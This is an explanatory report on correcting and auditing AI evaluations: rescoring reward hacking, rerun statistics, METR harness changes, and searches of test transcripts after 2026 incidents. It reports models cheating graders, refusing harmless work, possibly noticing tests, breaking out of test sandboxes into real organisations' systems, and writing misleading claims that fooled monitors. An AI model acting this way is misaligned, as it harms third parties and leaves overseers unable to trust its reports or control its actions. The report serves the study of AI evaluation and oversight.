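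This is recomputation, since GPT-5.4 did not attempt the tasks again. The grader correctly found that the submitted work passed its tests, so the original scores did not come from a bug. The reviewers had to judge whether a pass obtained in that way should count as evidence of ability.

Researchers can treat such a run in three ways, depending on which question they want to answer. Suppose a model attempts a ten-hour task ten times. It solves the task honestly three times, cheats five times and fails twice.

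- If cheating counts as failure, the success rate is 3 ÷ 10 = 30%. This is how often the model did the work as intended.
- If cheating counts as success, the rate is 8 ÷ 10 = 80%. This is how often it satisfied the grader.
- If the evaluators leave out the cheating, the rate is 3 ÷ 5 = 60%. This estimates how often the model would succeed if it never cheated, provided that the attempts in which it cheated were neither harder nor easier for it than the rest.

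The choice almost entirely determined the result for GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with its standard agent program. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the secret tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) published all three estimates.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
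|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The middle estimate is so uncertain because excluding the cheating left no results for several of the long tasks that determine where the curve falls to 50%. The upper end of its interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. METR also considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and called none of the three a robust measurement.

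The lowest estimate isn't necessarily the safest one to use. A model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, in which case 11.3 hours is too low. The estimate could also be too high, because undetected cheating still counts as success. For some decisions, the cheating is itself evidence. For example, a model that finds a hidden test suite has shown some skill at getting around security, which matters when judging whether it could help an attacker.

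METR based its risk assessment on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. This was reasonable, but the judgement depended little on the time horizon. Rescoring the same runs would not have changed that, because no transcript shows whether the model could have solved a task without cheating when it cheated. METR also suspects that the wording of the instructions affects how often models cheat. If so, the cheating rate partly reflects the test.

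### A repair that introduced a new error

Every correction described so far required somebody to change a program or a score, and a change can be wrong. Researchers documented such a case in their own work in Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*. They were checking whether five safety benchmarks measure what they should. They edited the questions in harmless ways, such as a new layout or a paraphrase, and in ways that ought to change the answer, such as turning a toxic statement into an innocent one. A good benchmark should respond much more to the second kind of edit, so they calculated

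ratio = effect of meaningful edits ÷ effect of harmless edits.

The "effect of harmless edits" was the larger of the effects of layout changes and paraphrases, with a minimum of 0.01 to avoid division by zero.

The audit began with a bug. One program applied layout edits to the questions, but the scoring program built its own questions separately and, on two benchmarks, did so without any of the edits. A check of the first program had found almost nothing wrong because that program did apply them.

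While repairing this, the team also changed how it scored ToxiGen, a benchmark in which a model classifies statements as toxic or not. The new program compared the model's probabilities for two next words, one for each answer. But it retrieved only the 50 most probable words, and for most statements neither answer was among them. In those cases, the program gave both answers a probability of zero and broke the tie by choosing whichever class was more common in the data.

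The harmless edits now had an effect of exactly zero, because the program gave the same answer regardless of the question. The meaningful edits still had an apparent effect of 0.2, because they changed which answer was correct. With the floor of 0.01, the ratio comes to

0.2 ÷ 0.01 = 20.

After the correct fix, the ratios for the two models were about 8 and 11. The new bug would therefore have made ToxiGen look more sensitive to meaning than it was, even though the calculation mostly left out the model's answers.

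Li and colleagues caught the bug because, after the rerun, they looked at the stored probabilities for each model and benchmark as well as the final ratios. An effect of exactly zero was not enough to reveal it, because their correct results also contain zeros, for example for paraphrased questions in one model's results on another benchmark. They replaced the program with one that requests the probabilities of the two answers directly, and wrote a test that fails if the bug returns.

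The case involved only two modest AI models and seven errors, one of which the repair caused. The case doesn't show how often repairs go wrong, and only the team itself has described what happened. But the lenient replay in τ²-bench was also a well-meant change that let a wrong score through, and Liu's first audit needed a correction too. It would be sensible to publish corrected results only after the repaired program has reproduced some results known to be right and has been shown not to reproduce the fault.

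### What has to be stored

Each of these corrections was possible because someone had kept a particular kind of record, and none could have been made from a final score alone.

| Correction | Records it depends on |
|---|---|
| Removing double costs | Every request to a language model, with an identifier for the response and for the entry that contains it |
| Grading the ungraded episodes | The agent's own actions in order, the starting database and the exact version of the test program |
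| Separating the agent from the grader | The author of every action: agent, simulated customer or grader |
| Regrading with new software | The versions of the grader and the tasks, and the mode of the run |
| Refitting METR's curve | The result of each attempt, the length and family of each task, and the fitting program |
| Rescoring for reward hacking | The full transcript, the original score, and the reviewers' decision with their reasons |
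| Finding the ToxiGen fault | The scorer's intermediate values, here the probabilities of the two answers |

HAL's records did not say who carried out each action, so Liu had to work it out by matching the list against the raw logs. The records also used zero for both "failed" and "never graded". Li and colleagues found the same problem in an older version of their own program, which could not read 56% of one model's answers on a benchmark and marked them as wrong. A harness should store "not graded" and "unreadable" as separate results, and evaluators should publish how many there were of each. Reporting an accuracy of 0.30 with a note that only 51% of the episodes had been graded would have given readers reason to doubt the score.

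Old values have to survive the correction. If METR had overwritten the original passes when it rescored GPT-5.4's runs, nobody could later apply a different rule for cheating or check whether the reviewers had been too strict. Li and colleagues suggest keeping a log with eight items for every error:

1. An identifier and the kind of error.
2. When and how somebody found it.
3. Which results it affected.
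4. How it appeared in the published numbers.
5. Whether it was there from the start or came from a repair.
6. What changed in the program, and a test that fails on the old version.
7. The affected results before and after.
8. Whether the error is now fixed, only disclosed, or out of scope.

This resembles the rack-up sheet that reactor owners keep, but adds the cause and the test. The before-and-after values are most useful to anyone who has to recheck a decision, because they show immediately whether the correction moved a score across a limit.

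Keeping full records conflicts to some extent with keeping tests secret. About 85% of METR's tasks are private, so that developers can't train on them. Outsiders can refit the curve from a list of passes and failures, but they would also need the task and the transcript to judge whether a success was honest. HAL encrypts its records but publishes the program that decrypts them, which wouldn't be acceptable for transcripts containing instructions for a real attack. Evaluators can still store such material in full and show it only to reviewers they trust.

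Even complete records only cover what happened in the original runs. When Liu graded the Generalist's unfinished conversations, the simulated customer could not reply, so nobody knows whether a further question would have led the agent to repair a failed booking or spoil a correct one. Finding out would take new runs, as would testing how a model does with a larger token budget or on a task whose loophole somebody has since closed.

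## Running a study again: an epidemic model and AI evaluations

Rerunning a program can show whether it still gives its published result and how much that result varies by chance. One of the most widely reported reruns of a safety model took place in 2020, during the coronavirus pandemic. It reproduced the published result, but later work showed that the model's forecasts were far less certain than they appeared from the published figures.

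### CovidSim and Report 9

On 16 March 2020 a team at Imperial College London led by Neil Ferguson published Report 9, which estimated how measures such as closing schools would affect deaths and the demand for hospital beds. Its model, now called CovidSim, simulates about 70 million people who live in households, go to school or work and infect one another. The results suggested that up to half a million people in the UK could die if the government did nothing. According to the University of Cambridge, commentators have named the model as one of the main reasons for the lockdown that followed.

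The team did not publish its code at first. *Critiqued Coronavirus Simulation Gets Thumbs up from Code-Checking Efforts* (Chawla, 2020) reported that software engineers who saw it that spring called it "horrible" and "a buggy mess". One complaint was that CovidSim did not always reproduce its own results. The program uses random numbers to decide who infects whom, but two runs with the same seed (the number that fixes the random sequence) should agree exactly. A team in Edinburgh reported that storing the data tables in a different format changed the forecast by around 80,000 deaths after 80 days. Imperial's programmers knew of small differences between identical runs and had always accepted them, because the model involves chance anyway. This defence is weak, because averaging many runs reduces the effect of chance but doesn't remove a bug that pushes every run in the same direction.

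Stephen Eglen, a Cambridge neuroscientist, had co-founded Codecheck, a scheme in which volunteers run the code behind scientific papers. He ran a rewritten version of CovidSim, and CODECHECK (2020) published his certificate on 29 May. Imperial College London's *Codecheck confirms reproducibility of COVID-19 model results* reports that Eglen's summary files were identical to those Ferguson had produced with the new code, and that most of the numbers differed from those in Report 9 by less than 5%. They differed because the new code gave the same answer every time, it used slightly different population data, and Eglen averaged ten runs where Report 9 had used one.

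The first comparison was a pure rerun and showed that the program worked on someone else's computer. The second came closer to testing Report 9, but only indirectly, because Eglen never ran the original code. A reader pointed this out in the BMJ's responses to *Effect of school closures on mortality from coronavirus disease 2019* (2020). Imperial released the original code that July after a freedom-of-information request, with a note that it would match Report 9 exactly only on a Windows machine with 32 processor cores. Another group later reproduced the published results exactly in a commercial cloud service, but could not do so on a Linux computer.

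Rice, Wynne and colleagues reran the rewritten code for *Effect of school closures on mortality from coronavirus disease 2019* (2020) and got essentially the same figures as Report 9. They also found that changing only the random numbers moved total deaths by around 5%. The differences Eglen found were therefore no larger than chance could produce, which is reassuring, but an old bug that had shifted the results by 3% would have gone unnoticed.

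### Assumptions that a rerun repeats

According to *CODECHECK* (Nüst and Eglen, 2021), a codecheck establishes that a program generates the output its authors claim, but not that it uses the right method for the question. Eglen, for example, did not review the epidemiology. A codecheck usually takes two to five hours of a person's time, plus computing time.

His rerun therefore repeated Imperial's assumptions along with its arithmetic. An important one was the reproduction number, the average number of people whom each infected person infects at the start of an epidemic. Report 9's mitigation scenarios used 2.2 and 2.4, but Rice and colleagues found that values between 3.0 and 3.5 fitted the actual deaths best. The difference grows quickly. Starting from one case, the fifth round of infections has

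2.4⁵ ≈ 80 new cases, or 3.0⁵ = 243.

The model also did not represent care homes as separate places, although many of the deaths occurred there. Running the program a thousand times with the same input files would not have revealed either problem.

Researchers in Amsterdam, London and Poznań tested some of CovidSim's assumptions with a sensitivity study, which changes a model's inputs to see how much the output changes. They picked the 19 of its 940 inputs that affected the results most, gave each a plausible range, and ran the program 3,000 times for each of two scenarios. In the stricter scenario, Report 9 had predicted 8,700 deaths over 800 days. The new runs predicted almost twice as many on average, and a few predicted five or six times as many. The inputs varied by about 20% of their average values and the predicted deaths by 61%, so the model magnified the uncertainty about threefold,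 compared with twofold in the other scenario.

Three inputs caused about half of the variation in the stricter scenario and two thirds in the other. They were how long people take to become infectious, how soon the sick isolate, and how well social distancing works. Modellers could hardly have known these values precisely in March 2020, but they could have published a range.

Even the wide ranges did not match the real death toll well, and in the stricter scenario they were clearly too low. The researchers had varied the inputs but kept the model's structure and the scenario fixed. However, Imperial's Report 9 did not claim to forecast the death toll. It mainly argued that the government had to combine several measures and that doing nothing would be disastrous. The second conclusion was the most important, and it relied least on the disputed code because a hand calculation supports it. If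 a disease kills 1% of those it infects and spreads through most of a population of 70 million, hundreds of thousands of people die.

### How much two AI runs differ by chance

An AI evaluation involves chance too, because a language model usually picks each token at random from a set of likely ones. An agent that chooses a different first command may take a different route through the whole task.

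Suppose a model attempts 200 tasks once each and passes half of them. The standard deviation of its score, a measure of how far chance typically moves it, is

√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 200) = 0.035, or 3.5 percentage points.

The difference between two independent scores varies more, because chance affects both:

3.5 × √2 = 5 points.

About 95% of such differences are smaller than 1.96 standard deviations, or 9.8 points. If the first run gives 50% and the second 58%, chance alone could easily explain the difference.

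This calculation treats the runs as if each had its own random set of tasks. In a rerun the tasks are the same, and some are so easy or so hard for the model that their results never change. Evaluators can take advantage of this by pairing the results, which means comparing each task with itself and counting only the changes. If nothing but chance is at work, a change from fail to pass is as likely as the reverse, and 95% of the differences between runs are within

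1.96 × √(number of changed results) ÷ number of tasks.

If the model always passes 80 of the tasks, always fails 80 and passes the other 40 half the time, about 20 results will change between the runs. The formula then gives 1.96 × √20 ÷ 200 = 4.4 points, less than half the earlier figure. If the model had a 50% chance of passing every task, about 100 results would change and the formula would give 9.8 points again.

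Pairing can therefore reveal a change that isn't clear from the two scores alone. If 15 tasks go from fail to pass and 5 go from pass to fail, the score rises by 5 points. That rise would be unremarkable between independent runs, but in paired runs chance would normally produce a change of no more than 4.4 points. The evaluators should look for a cause, such as a repaired tool or an answer that has appeared online. They can do this only if they kept the result of every task.

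More attempts also help, and ten at each task in both runs shrink the 4.4 points to about 1.4. But neither pairing nor repetition shows how the model would do on tasks outside the set. The real uncertainty is also larger than these formulas suggest, because the model tends to pass or fail related tasks together.

Chance also lets developers choose a convenient result. Suppose a company has promised extra safeguards for any model that scores 50% or more on these 200 tasks. Its model always passes 82, always fails 78 and passes the other 40 half the time, so its long-run average is 51%. A single run has about a 21% chance of scoring below 50%. If the company runs the test three times and reports the lowest score, the chance rises to about 52%. The company should decide before the first run how many runs to do and how to combine their scores.

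### What else changes between runs

Developers update their models, sometimes under the same general name, and later withdraw the old versions. METR measured the March and November 2023 versions of GPT-4. On METR's older set of tasks, the November version had a 50% time horizon of 8.5 minutes, compared with 5.4 for the March version. On the newer set, they were almost equal, at 3.6 and 3.5 minutes. An evaluator who records only "GPT-4" can't tell whether a difference in results comes from the update or from something else.

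OpenAI points out that a harness that stores earlier steps and retries failed actions may let a model finish a long task that it never completes in a simpler harness. In OpenAI's own hacking tests, GPT-5.5 did better when the harness condensed the older parts of a long session and kept the important details. The token budget can also have a large effect. The UK's AI Security Institute got gains of up to 59% by making the budget ten times larger. A higher score from a rerun with a larger budget therefore doesn't by itself mean that the old score was wrong.

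Leaked tasks mostly affect comparisons between an old model and a new one that may have seen the answers in training. Leaving out the public tasks usually changed METR's estimates little, but it lowered the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 by 40%. An unchanged model can also benefit if it can browse the web and someone has posted the solutions since the first run.

A model may also refuse a task it could do. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 clearly refused requests without good reason in about 4% of conversations, and Claude Sonnet 4 in less than 1%. The scenarios were deliberately extreme, so the rates do not apply to ordinary tests, but the refusals were most common when the request was harmless work in fields such as cybersecurity, where evaluators look for dangerous abilities. A developer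 can also switch off some of its filters for a test, and an outsider who repeats the test with the filters on may get a lower score from the same model. Counting refusals separately from failures would show why the score was lower.

Evaluation awareness, when a model recognises or appears to recognise that it is being tested, is harder to correct for. OpenAI describes a test of GPT-5.5 by Apollo, a company that studies deception by AI models. Apollo suggested to the model that a high score might lead the developer to remove its abilities or block its release. In 52% of these samples, the model's written reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected a test, compared with none in the versions without that threat. It still answered almost every question correctly. A model that did hold back would also do so in a rerun, and both scores would be low for the same reason, which is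 a common-mode error.

### METR's change of software and tasks

In January 2026 METR changed both its harness and its tasks, then tested many models again. It moved from Vivaria, a program it had built in 2023, to Inspect, an open-source program from the UK's AI Security Institute. It also revised 53 tasks, added 73 and removed 15, which took the set from 170 to 228. Some of the revised or removed tasks had confusing instructions or faulty scoring, or made cheating easy. These are some of the 50% horizons, in minutes, as published before METR corrected its curve fitting that March, which lowered the recent ones somewhat.

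| Model | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Estimated time horizons fell for the old models and rose for the new ones, so progress looked faster. The doubling time for models since 2023 went from 165 days to 131. The doubling time for the whole trend since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but this is weaker evidence of stability than it seems. METR had not rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so both versions of the trend line start from the same three points.

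If METR had published only the table, nobody could have told whether the software or the tasks had caused the changes. It also ran three models in all four combinations, again in minutes:

| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

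For o3, the new software lowered the estimate by 17% on the old tasks and raised it by 3% on the new ones. The new tasks raised the estimate by 23% in Vivaria and 53% in Inspect, so the change of tasks mattered more than the change of software for this model. METR concludes that the new tasks and random variation explain most of the changes, and that the software explains a fairly small share.

METR also compared the two programs' results task by task for five models on the old set of tasks. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria, perhaps because Vivaria's prompts suited them. The other three showed no significant difference, even though Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon went from 122 minutes in Vivaria to 164 in Inspect, so a 34% rise on unchanged tasks may be mostly chance. METR did not publish a separate figure for the variation between identical runs, which it could have measured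 by running one model several times in each program. Its confidence intervals also include variation from the choice of tasks, which makes them too wide for judging a rerun on the same tasks.

The new estimates mostly fell within the old intervals, but this was not a replication like Eglen's rerun. METR thinks the added tasks probably differ somewhat in difficulty from the old ones, so the new horizon measures a slightly different quantity. It considers the new set better, partly because it has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14. The upper limit of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. However, METR has measured how long people need for only 5 of those 31 tasks and estimated the time for the rest. A rerun with another AI model reuses those estimates, just as Eglen's rerun reused the reproduction number.

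### Tests by other laboratories and by governments

In June and July 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own internal tests on each other's public models. Neither company set out to replicate the other's published results. Each relaxed some of its filters so that the other could complete its tests. Anthropic's half, which Bowman and colleagues describe, covered GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, with Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 for comparison. An agent based on Claude Opus 4 played the users in more than a thousand long conversations with each model, starting from 250 prompts, and another copy of Claude graded the behaviour.

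The team rated o3's behavior as good as or better than that of Anthropic's own models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely to help simulated users with clearly harmful requests, such as planning an attack, when the instructions encouraged this. These new results about models OpenAI had already released could reveal problems that OpenAI had not tested for, but not whether any score OpenAI had published was right.

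Bowman and colleagues warn against precise comparisons between the two companies' models. They knew their own models better, they could not read the OpenAI models' private reasoning, and their software did not work with o3-pro. The absolute scores depended on a fairly arbitrary choice of prompts. Claude also graded its own company's models, although it usually could not see which model it was grading. To test for favouritism without new runs, they could have had OpenAI's models grade the same stored conversations.

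The international network of AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test AI models, has come closer to repeating results. In its first joint test, in 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model whose weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) anyone can download. A 2025 exercise tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and hacking ability. The main purpose was to compare testing methods, not to confirm a developer's claims. The scores were new, but when several institutes run the same test on the same model, each run also repeats the others. Because the weights are the same, a difference in results points to the testing software, the settings, the grading or chance.

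### Who can repeat an AI result

Outsiders can repeat a result most reliably when the weights, the tasks and the harness are all public. The developer can't alter or withdraw copies of a model that other people already have, so a test of Llama 3.1 405B on public tasks should remain repeatable as long as someone has the computers to run it.

Outsiders can repeat tests of a model that its developer offers only as an online service, but only for a limited time. They need the same version of the model, the same filters and a full description of the first run. OpenAI wants evaluation reports to list the model, its reasoning setting, tools, harness and safeguards, as well as the turns, tokens, attempts and time allowed. It also asks outside evaluators who test its models' abilities to run at least a baseline in Codex, its coding agent, which gives others a common starting point. Private tasks,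 such as most of METR's, also limit who can repeat a test.

Only the developer can rerun tests on a model it has not released, unless it gives others access. The same is true of tests that require turning off the model's filters, reading its private reasoning, or using a withdrawn model whose weights the company has kept. Many of the results behind a release decision come from such tests, because developers run the most important tests before the public has the model. An outside evaluator with temporary access can make one of these results more credible, but can't return a year later to investigate a suspected error. A developer could solve this by keeping the exact version of the model and its test harness working for an agreed number of years, and by promising a named evaluator access.

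Some results can no longer be repeated by anyone. METR gave new estimates for only 14 of its 33 models. Some of the others were no longer public, some of the oldest would have needed major changes to the harness, and METR skipped others because they were too far behind the best models to affect the trend. It tested o1-preview and one early version of GPT-4 on the new tasks in the old software before they became unavailable. Their developer may still have the weights, but once a company deletes a model, nobody can repeat the tests on it. A test can also become impossible to repeat while the model still exists, if it used a live website that has since changed, or if another AI model that played the user or graded the answers is gone. Repeating Anthropic's tests of o3, for instance, requires both o3 and the version of Claude Opus 4 that questioned it. Once either is gone, investigators have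 only the stored conversations.

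## Searching past AI test runs after an incident

Developers can also search stored conversations to find where else a fault occurred, as part of an extent-of-condition review. Shell did such a review for its Draugen platform after Sleipner A sank, and Duke Energy did one for its finished reactor analyses. AI developers had far more records to search in 2026, after models taking hacking tests attacked the computers of real organisations.

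### The steps of the search

1. Describe the fault and the conditions that allow it.
2. List all past work in which those conditions could have existed.
3. Choose a sign that the fault would have left in the records.
4. Screen the records for that sign.
5. Examine everything the screen flags, and confirm or reject each case.
6. Take each confirmed case through the correction sequence.
7. Test the search on cases already known, and widen it if a new case turns up outside the list.

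The description in step 1 determines how much to search. If the battery company describes its fault as a wrong airflow for one type of fan, it has two rooms to check, but if it describes the fault as a data sheet that doesn't match the equipment, it has to check every machine it owns.

The screen can miss a real case or raise a false alarm about a harmless one. When real cases are rare, even a good screen produces mostly false alarms. Suppose that in 10 of 100,000 test runs a model attacked an outside system, and that a program flags 90% of those runs and 2% of the harmless ones. It finds 9 real cases along with about 2,000 harmless runs. A slower second check then recognises 90% of the real cases and wrongly confirms 1% of the harmless ones, which leaves about 8 real cases and 20 false alarms. People can read 28 transcripts, but the two stages together find only

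0.9 × 0.9 = 81%

of the real cases. It is therefore better to let the first stage flag too much, because the second can reject a false alarm but never sees a run that the first one missed. Neither stage can find anything in runs that nobody put on the list in step 2.

### Anthropic's first search

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had left an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Anthropic's subsequent search of its own past test runs, which began on 23 July. That day, the company found transcripts in which its model Claude might have reached the internet, and it immediately stopped all its hacking tests. The US Department of Energy requires its contractors to follow the same order. By the next day, Anthropic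 had identified three incidents. On 27 July, it notified the three affected organisations and Irregular, the contractor that had supplied the tests.

These were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated network and find a hidden piece of information. The instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have got online. In six of them, or about one in 23,500, a model gained unauthorised access to real systems. Four of the six involved the same company. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* gives a consistent rate of fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed anything, so waiting for complaints would not have uncovered the incidents.

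### The incident it missed

A fourth incident had happened in January, during a test of an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. In its September report, Anthropic said it had relied on an AI agent for the first search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. That search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff found the set in August while assembling records for METR, and scanning it revealed the fourth incident.

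By this account the search failed at step 2, so a more accurate screen would not have helped. Comparing the list of transcripts with an independent record of all the tests run, such as the contractor's invoices, might have exposed the gap.

The January run also revealed a different fault. The model had accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but an error in Anthropic's harness made the command to quit fail. The model tried to give up seven more times. A review of that fault would have to cover every run in which a model tried to stop, whether or not it had internet access.

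Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training records and many tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%. At one minute per transcript, a person working 2,000 hours a year would need 77 years to read them, so Anthropic had Claude read them. Ordinary security software would have helped little because, as Irregular points out, it flags attacks, which the model is assigned to carry out in a hacking test.

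The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. This is a useful but weak check, because a search with only a 47% chance of finding each incident would still find all four about 5% of the time, and Anthropic already knew about these four when it designed the search. Reading a random sample of the unflagged transcripts would not rule out missed incidents either. If 3,000 of them contained no incident, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, or more than 470,000 incidents. Planting invented incidents among the transcripts, as Panko planted errors in a spreadsheet, would give a better estimate of how many the search misses.

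The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* remarked that almost no other developer could search on this scale, and that it still took until August to find an incident from January. But the large search came after that discovery, which happened because Anthropic was preparing to show its records to an outsider.

More cases followed in October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes unintended actions by Claude on real websites, including some government agencies' sites. According to a White House statement quoted in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*, the company discovered them in late September, after publishing the results of the large search. Anthropic considers them much less severe than the hacking incidents, so they don't contradict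 its September result, but they show that the result didn't rule out other unintended actions by Claude. They may have been too mild to count in that search, or outside the records it covered.

### When the screener accepts the model's explanation

An AI screener can be misled by the transcript it reads. Separately from its large search, Anthropic tested some new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after a run and look for sabotage or extreme recklessness. They would have missed the incident involving Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, because Mythos 5 kept writing that the internet it had reached was simulated, and the monitors treated this claim as true.

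One of Anthropic's experiments suggests that a screener might do better if it saw the model's actions and the outputs that came back, but not the model's explanations. The researchers took the outputs that Mythos 5 had received from other computers during the incident and showed them to fresh copies of the model, one at a time and without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly drawn that conclusion only three times, in about 1% of its actions. The experiment didn't test a search method or measure how many false alarms this approach would cause.

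Anthropic's staff had relied on the model's explanations too. In July they called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (a model's tendency to act as its developers intend). In September they concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. They wrote that they should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had said.

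They also revised a more hopeful finding from July, that the newest of the three models stopped its attack once it realised the target was real. When they later restarted this model many times from the same point in the stored transcript, it stopped in only about 5% of the continuations. The figure is rough because another Claude model simulated the replies from outside computers, but the original decision to stop was probably luck.

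### What OpenAI and Irregular checked

OpenAI (2026) reported on 4 August that two outside testers had told it about incidents involving its models. One of them, Irregular, contacted OpenAI on 29 July, two days after Anthropic had contacted Irregular. A model had broken into a real website with the same name as the invented target. OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face incident had prompted Anthropic's search, and within about a week of that disclosure OpenAI learned of a second fault affecting its own models. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* adds that Irregular also ran the environment in which a Meta model attacked an outside company. A supplier's fault can affect all its customers, as happened with Westinghouse's cooling models, and the supplier is in the best position to search for it among them.

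The other tester, the UK's AI Security Institute, had deliberately given the models internet access, so a search for misconfigured connections would not have covered its tests.

| Tests | Who found the problem | How | What else they checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, in Irregular's environment | Anthropic | Search of its own transcripts | 141,006 runs, then about 481 million transcripts |
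| OpenAI's models, in Irregular's environment | Irregular | Investigation of its environment | "All relevant logs", with the audit still open |
| OpenAI's and another developer's models, at the AI Security Institute | The institute | Monitoring noticed unusual data transfers | Found 19 unsanctioned actions, two of them by an OpenAI model |

In its August post, OpenAI promised to review how it arranges outside tests, but didn't mention searching its own past runs. Irregular did not publish how many runs it had checked or what method it used. It traced the problem to a single scenario, the one with the unlucky company name, whereas Anthropic wrote that each of its three incidents came from a different scenario. Step 1 needs to cover only one scenario if the name was at fault, but every scenario in that environment if the open connection was. Anthropic's account supports the wider search. Irregular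 has a commercial interest in the fault being narrow, but it also acknowledged that most of the problems came from how it controlled internet access.

### What happened to the test scores

Nobody appears to have said publicly whether the scores from the faulty environments were withdrawn or corrected, or whether the tests were rerun. Anthropic's July post and the accounts by OpenAI and Irregular don't mention it. The tests were meant to help developers judge how dangerous the models' hacking abilities were, so the scores may have influenced decisions about safeguards.

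The scores could be wrong even though there were few incidents. Anthropic counted the runs in which a model broke into somebody's system, but a model that only looked up a technique online would also have had help that the test was meant to exclude, so its score would be too high. A model that spent hours on the wrong target could have failed a task it was able to solve, so its score would be too low. ComplexDiscovery describes a clear case from another tester, Frontier Security. A network setting let Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, reach a website that held the benchmark's answers, and the model read them instead of solving the task.

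Anthropic could bound the effect, as with faulty benchmark tasks, by calculating the score twice, first counting every run that used the open connection as a failure and then counting each as a pass. If the two scores fell on different sides of a limit, Anthropic would need to rerun the affected tasks in a sealed environment.

In new tests, Anthropic simulated the incidents and found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs of one scenario, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. These figures show how the models behave in a broken test, but they do not correct the old scores for hacking ability.

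METR may shed more light on this. Its agreement with Anthropic covers an initial eight weeks and gives it access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. By early November it did not seem to have published any findings on the four incidents, but it had published two other documents about Anthropic. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on the company's August report. The other document, published on 5 November, is about how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. The Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that it is separate from the investigation of the hacking incidents.

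### Keeping logs out of the agent's reach

All these searches depend on accurate records, and investigators have found that some records written by AI agents were false. Investigators therefore need to check an agent's own summary of its work. A separate program has to write the log and store it where the agent has no permission to change or delete anything.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. The agent also showed some deception in 25 of them, and in five it took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. No agent in these cases effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs. This is encouraging, but an agent that had erased its traces completely would probably not be on the list.

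An independent record makes such a gap easier to notice. If a device outside the test environment records every connection, investigators can compare its list with the transcripts. A connection that appears only on the device's list means the transcript is incomplete. The same device could have shown on the first day that Irregular's tests were online, without anyone having to interpret the models' reasoning.

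Logging also needs its own setting, separate from the one for safety filters. In a separate lapse at Anthropic, one setting turned off both the filters and the logging of flagged messages. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that, as a result, only the raw transcripts could show what had got through. Developers also have to keep the records long enough. Anthropic found the January incident in August, about seven months later. If it had deleted its transcripts after six months, the search would have found only three incidents.

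## Outside review of AI safety cases

Complete logs and correct test scores can still lead to a bad decision if the argument connecting them is wrong. Finding the mistake takes careful readers, preferably people who don't work for the company that wrote the argument. Anthropic publishes its safety cases as risk reports, and since 2025 it has let METR review several of them.

### One test under two claims

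Suppose a company wants to release an AI model and makes this argument:

- Main claim: releasing the model will not lead to serious hacking attacks.
  - Claim 1: the model is too weak to break into a well-defended network.
    - Test A: the model solved 10 of 100 hacking tasks.
  - Claim 2: the company would block an attacker before an attack succeeded.
    - Test B: the company's monitor flagged 80 of 100 staged attacks.
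    - Test A again: the model usually fails, so an attacker has to try many times, and the monitor gets many chances.

On each attempt, the chance that the attack succeeds without a flag is 0.1 × 0.2 = 2%, and the chance of a flag is 80%. In the other 18% of cases the attacker tries again. If a flag ends the attack, and the monitor notices successful and failed attempts equally often, the attacker beats the monitor in

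2 ÷ (2 + 80) = 2.4% of cases.

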